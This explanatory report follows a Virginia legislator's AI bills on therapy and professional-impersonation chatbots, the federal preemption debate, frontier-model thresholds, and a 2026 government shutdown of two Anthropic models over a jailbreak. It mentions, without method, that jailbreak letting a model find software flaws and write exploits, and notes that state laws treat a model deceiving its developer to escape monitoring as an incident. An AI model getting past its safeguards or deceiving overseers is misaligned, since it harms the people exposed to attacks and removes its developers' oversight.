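Virginia's total BEAD allocation was close to $1.5 billion, but the threat covered only "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state pays for its internet connections. Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, said in an interview for WHRO's *Trump order looms as Virginia legislators consider regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that $300 million was at risk. He told a hearing that it was more than $800 million, according to Cardinal News (2026). The Commerce Department had until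 March to name the laws it considered onerous, so legislators voting in February largely had to guess which bills would put the money at risk.

Maldonado doubted that the order was constitutional. She also told VPM News that her bill on children's use of chatbots was probably safe, since Trump had let states regulate child safety. This was too hopeful, because Trump had told his advisers to exempt child-safety laws from the legislation they drafted for Congress but had made no such exception for the broadband money. She became more cautious after the White House warned Utah, a Republican state, about a bill that also dealt with child safety.

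### What stopped HB 668 and HB 669?

Maldonado filed two other bills on 13 January 2026 to keep AI from doing the work of licensed professionals. Neither dealt with discrimination or required an impact assessment, so they were not the health care version of HB 2094 she had described in November.

HB 668 was about mental health care. Maldonado modelled it on an Illinois law, according to *Lawmakers advance new limits on mental health chatbots*. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 668* (2026), a therapist could have used AI to schedule appointments, or to write notes from a recorded session if the patient had agreed in writing. The bill would have barred therapists from letting AI talk a patient through a panic attack or judge the patient's mood. It would also have prohibited anyone from offering AI therapy to the public without a licensed provider. The maximum penalty would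 have been $10,000.

A House subcommittee voted 6 to 4 on 4 February to table the bill, and it went no further. The only account of the debate, Citizen Portal's *Subcommittee tables proposal to limit therapy chatbots, citing scope and penalty concerns* (2026), is an AI-generated summary and should be read with some caution. It reports that psychologists, social workers and doctors supported the bill, while industry groups and some members objected to its penalties and definitions and saw no clear need for it under existing law. The summary doesn't mention Trump's order.

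The Senate had passed a companion bill 39 to 0 the day before. On 2 March, Hayes's committee postponed that bill to the next session, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026). The order is a more plausible cause of this postponement, because Hayes had by then announced that no AI bill could advance if it endangered the broadband money. He also required that bills not conflict with Virginia's privacy law or exceed what the budget provided for.

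HB 669 would have stopped companies from offering chatbots that posed as doctors, lawyers or other licensed professionals, or that gave advice only those professionals may give. Maldonado's first version let injured people sue. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 669* (2026) shows that the technology committee replaced that provision with one that let only the attorney general enforce the bill, gave companies 30 days to fix a violation, and set penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. The committee then approved the bill 20 to 1.

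Two days later an Appropriations subcommittee, also chaired by Hayes, tabled it 5 to 0. Another AI-generated summary, Citizen Portal's *Appropriations Committee tables four AI-related bills in a single block* (2026), reports no debate. The delegate who made the motion said only that tabling the four bills was the most appropriate step at that point.

Money could have been the reason. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) found that the first version needed no new funding, but the committee later gave enforcement to the attorney general. Budget requests from members of the Virginia General Assembly include $150,000 a year for HB 669.

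VPM News found that sponsors of failed AI bills mostly blamed Trump's order, and it may well have hurt HB 668 and HB 669. But Maldonado's best-known remark on the subject, about the order's "chilling effect," concerned her separate bill on companion chatbots. Nobody seems to have publicly given the order as the reason for tabling HB 668 or HB 669.

Democrats also disagreed about how much the order explained why AI bills had stalled. Hayes withdrew his own bill on ticket-buying bots after a review involving Spanberger's office flagged it as a risk to the broadband money. Senator Saddam Salim, whose bill on AI in insurance claims the House postponed, told Cardinal News that his colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" for excessive caution. Hayes also told VPM News that he thought many of the AI bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology," a reason that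 would have applied without Trump's order.

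## What has Maldonado argued since leaving office?

Since joining ITIF in June 2026, Maldonado has written mostly about what Congress should do. She soon had to take a position on a federal bill that would override some state AI laws.

### The Great American AI Act

Four days after Maldonado's resignation took effect, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was public, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte, a California Republican, had defended the ten-year moratorium, and Trahan is a Massachusetts Democrat. The 269-page draft covered teacher training, layoffs and cybersecurity, but it centered on rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

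The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the main duties. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed private auditor to check that the plan was good enough and that the developer was following it. Developers would have 15 days to report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body within NIST. The deadline would be 24 hours if someone might soon die or suffer serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

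For three years, states could not enforce any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. They would keep their laws on how people use or deploy AI, their general laws on matters such as consumer protection, and ordinary lawsuits for harm. State attorneys general could request the incident reports and audits, and could sue to stop violations. The clause would probably most affect the frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

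The draft was much narrower than the moratorium, which had also covered AI systems and automated decisions. Colorado could probably enforce its rules on the retail chain's hiring tool under the draft, which the moratorium would have prevented.

In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado called the draft "one of the most serious federal attempts yet" at a coherent national framework. She approved of its transparency rules, its licensed auditors and its federal standard, which she said would prevent "conflicting mandates" from fragmenting the country's AI market. She also asked for stronger independent reviews, a threshold for frontier models that would adjust as the technology changes, preemption terms that took account of states' concerns while enabling innovation, and transparency about AI's "full footprint, not just its most dramatic failure modes". She did not specify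 what she meant by "full footprint", which could mean discrimination, electricity use or lost jobs.

Her support for the auditors is consistent with her record. In Virginia she had worried that too few people could audit AI systems, and a licensing scheme with guaranteed customers would give people a reason to train as auditors. In 2026 Virginia passed a law requiring the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, on which she had sat, to study a similar scheme.

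The preemption clause is harder to reconcile with it. If Virginia had enacted HB 2094, the retail chain's duties would probably have survived, since they concerned the use of a tool. The software company's duties would have been more vulnerable to preemption. Maldonado had wanted developers to test for bias before release, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that development and deployment are hard to separate when a law affects how a company trains, tests or designs a model beforehand. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, raises the related problem that companies keep changing their models after release through further training and updates.

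The federal standard that Maldonado praised could have blocked some of the early checks she had once prioritized. A state could reply that the clause covered only models and that a hiring tool is a product, perhaps with a model inside it, and courts might have accepted this. In her statement, Maldonado didn't propose wording to protect those checks, specify which state concerns she had in mind, or say whether three years was too long.

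Others objected to the clause outright. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a report reprinted by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed its preemption of state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reports opposition from industry and labour groups.

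Steinhauser's test is sensible, and the draft did not clearly pass it even on frontier models. New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while the draft would usually allow 15 days. State laws also count a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as an incident, and the draft left that out. But neither California nor New York had anything like the draft's licensed auditors. Whether the trade was worth making depends on how much one trusts those auditors, so Maldonado was right to ask for stronger reviews.

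### Which models count as frontier models?

Maldonado explained her request for a moving threshold in an essay of 28 August. Legislators want to pick out the few models that could contribute to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. California, New York, Illinois and the federal draft all identify these models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26. The European Union sets a lower threshold, 10^25, but lets a developer show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

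In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argued that these numbers have no strong technical basis. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule meant for a handful of models would eventually cover many more.

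The number of training operations is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. They can also use distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which puts it over the threshold. Another company could distil it into a model that does nearly everything the first can but needs only a twentieth as many training operations, far below the threshold. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

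She concluded that the threshold would impose what she called a "compliance tax" on harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Her second criticism is more convincing. As she noted, California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so 200 models above the threshold would not mean 200 companies with heavy new duties. A large company could also cover several models with one risk plan. But a revenue rule doesn't help with a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

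She proposed that Congress have CAISI write a definition based on the capabilities that make catastrophic harm possible, consult companies about it, and update it regularly. The draft already did part of this by having CAISI's director recommend each year, from 2028, whether to change key definitions. Maldonado wanted more than recommendations, and pointed out that the European Commission can change its threshold itself.

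Under a definition based on capabilities, a company has to build and test a model to learn whether the definition covers it, and by then someone could steal the model. The company can calculate the number of training operations before it starts. The European law avoids some of this trouble by using that number as a first filter and allowing evidence about capabilities to overturn the result. Maldonado cited the law with approval, but she did not say whether CAISI should keep a number as a first filter.

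Near the end of the essay, she turned to the subject of HB 2094. She wrote that frontier laws are not designed to protect privacy or civil rights. She placed rules on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data in a "separate, but important, layer" that covers how people use a system "rather than how they build it". She wanted the two sets of laws to stay distinct but refer to each other where useful.

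In early 2025 she had said that HB 2094 was "focusing first on developers". The two positions are not quite opposites, since the final bill left the impact assessment to deployers. The essay also describes existing laws and does not say that builders should have no duties. But one of her examples, Colorado's replacement law, still makes developers document known risks and limits, so it partly regulates building too.

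The distinction matters to the 400 applicants whom the chain's tool rejected. The software company decided which application features the tool would score, and the chain may have no way to change them. A law that covered only the use of such tools would hold the chain responsible for a fault it could not fix.

### Switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone. The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that gets around a model's safeguards. It believed the jailbreak would let Fable 5 find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and worked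 on other companies' models too. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to about 100 vetted American institutions.

In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (3 August), Maldonado objected mainly to how the government had made the decision. It had presented its evidence verbally and settled the matter through private letters. It never published what had triggered the order or what had satisfied it. Accounts still conflicted over whether Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. American Action Forum also attributed the confusion to the lack of a statute.

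She proposed that the government give a company written notice, time to respond and fix the problem, clear deadlines and a way to appeal. Under her proposal, officials in the Fable 5 case would have described the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence and given it a set period to repair its safeguards and prove the repair worked. If that failed, they could have restricted the particular behaviour or limited access to approved users. A worldwide shutdown would have been the last resort. She argued that the arrangement for Mythos 5 proved that narrower options had existed.

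Maldonado also wanted Congress to write into law a June 2026 executive order that let developers voluntarily show the government new models before release. She asked for protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and for a common scale for rating jailbreaks, so that regulators and companies would mean the same thing by "severe risk."

This is a good procedure for a flaw that can wait a few weeks, but it is less clear what should happen when one can't. Maldonado made an exception for a "credible risk of catastrophic harm", yet Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether such a risk existed. An emergency rule could let officials act first and make them defend the order before a judge within days. Her essay doesn't discuss such a rule, though it would have been the most useful part of the procedure in June.

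She would also have required the government to show, before restricting an American model, that foreign or openly downloadable models did not already have the same capability. The reasoning is that a restriction achieves nothing if attackers can switch to another model. That holds if the other model is as good and as easy to use. If it is slower or needs an expert to run it, a restriction might still stop less skilled attackers, so officials would have to compare the models rather than just confirm that an alternative exists.

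### Judging data-centre projects

Maldonado returned to state policy in October in *Establish a Common Framework for Evaluating Data-Center Projects* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). Data centres bring investment and tax revenue, but they can also need new power lines, generators and water systems. She proposed that states use a common method to judge large projects whose developers want public money or need discretionary approval.

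A state agency would collect figures from the developer on electricity, water, jobs, tax and environmental effects, and publish an assessment before officials committed to anything. If a developer promised 1,000 jobs and asked for $100 million in tax relief, but 950 of the jobs ended with construction, the state would be giving up $2 million for each permanent job. Officials could then ask whether the developer would build there without the tax relief, and write its promises into an agreement with reporting requirements. She wrote that developers should also pay an appropriate share of the grid costs they cause, so that households don't pay them through their bills.

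Like an impact assessment, the method requires someone to write down who gains and who might lose before a decision is final. It is stricter than HB 2094 in one way, because a public agency, rather than the company, would do the assessing.

Maldonado argued that a shared method would make projects easier to compare, spare developers duplicate reports and let them know what information they must provide. It would also reduce the risk of a "patchwork of state requirements". Opponents of HB 2094 had used the word "patchwork" against her. Her solution was similar to the one she proposed in 2024 and 2025, when she wanted states to share model bills. States would again keep their authority and could reach different conclusions from the same kind of evidence. Nothing would stop a state from altering the method, which was also a weakness of her earlier proposal. She wanted data-centre operators,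 utilities and local governments to help develop the method, but did not say who would lead the work or settle their disagreements.

### Has her position changed?

Maldonado and her new employer were on opposite sides over the moratorium in 2025. She opposed it, and ITIF regretted its loss that July.

Maldonado's support for the Great American AI Act doesn't mean she now agrees with ITIF in that argument. The best point in her 2025 open letter, that the moratorium offered no replacement for state laws, doesn't apply to the 2026 draft. The draft included federal rules, left decisions about jobs and loans mostly to the states, and would have restored their powers over model development after three years. She already considered state law a second choice in 2025, so she could support the draft without changing her mind.

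She also kept some of her priorities from the legislature. Under HB 2094, companies could be given time to fix a violation, and in her shutdown essay she asks the Commerce Department for much the same. As a Virginia legislator she wanted requirements that would outlast whoever was in office, and in August 2026 she still wanted lasting rules, this time through a federal statute that future administrations could not easily reverse.

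The open letter's states' rights argument, however, counts against a three-year preemption clause with federal rules as well as a ten-year clause without them. In her June statement, Maldonado treated preemption as a question of scope and duration, so she has either changed her mind or never put much weight on the states' rights argument. Nine people wrote the letter, so she may not have cared equally about every paragraph.

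Her view of costs seems to have moved further. The letter played down both the cost of regulation and the race with China. In 2026 she wrote of a "compliance tax" on developers, and described the Fable 5 shutdown as "a gift to Chinese open-weight developers", whose models anyone can download and no American official can recall. The difference is partly one of subject, since taking a model away from hospitals and companies around the world costs far more than making a shop assess its hiring tool. But she worries about American leadership in most of her ITIF work, and that worry was the main argument of the people she was answering in 2025.

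Maldonado's position on existing law has also changed. In 2025 she wanted early checks in addition to existing discrimination law. A June 2026 filing to the European Commission, which ITIF lists under her name, argues that regulators should not restrict useful AI to prevent harms that existing law already covers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Youngkin said something similar about HB 2094. The filing was about copyright, and she could think that copyright law works well and discrimination law doesn't, but she has not explained when she thinks existing law is enough.

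It fits the institute's general approach. According to ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* page, a few concerns about AI "require regulations addressing AI specifically, but most do not". Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, went further in the center's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), published after the November elections. He warned against an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans that might pause AI development, heavily tax AI companies or pass "expansive regulations covering everything from model safety to competition policy". He preferred a coalition that would speed up adoption with "sensible safeguards".

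Castro signed that essay but Maldonado did not, so it is not evidence of her views. Both think data centres should pay their share of electricity costs. They may disagree about how much regulation is sensible, since she sponsored a good deal of it and he wrote mostly about investment, research and robots.

The subjects she writes about have changed most. None of the eight recent publications on her ITIF profile is mainly about algorithmic discrimination. Two are about foreign companies copying American models through distillation, two are about copyright, and the rest are about frontier models, shutdowns, data centres and employment statistics. She has not withdrawn any of her arguments for HB 2094, and she calls discrimination rules important in the August essay. Think tank staff write partly about what their employer and Congress are discussing that month, so it is hard to tell from outside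 how much of the change is her own choice.

### The federal bills of late 2026

In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier section of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors still promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

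By early December that had changed. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger proposals had appeared: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft House bill called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable" in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

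Maldonado does not seem to have commented on these versions. As of 3 December, the newest piece on her profile was a 5 November essay in which she asked for better federal data on AI and work. Her August essays suggest she would want anyone with the power to block a model to give written reasons and allow appeals. Her view of how the bills treat state law is harder to guess. They would let California and New York go further than Congress, which is what she asked for as a legislator, but companies would then face the conflicting mandates she praised the June draft for preventing.
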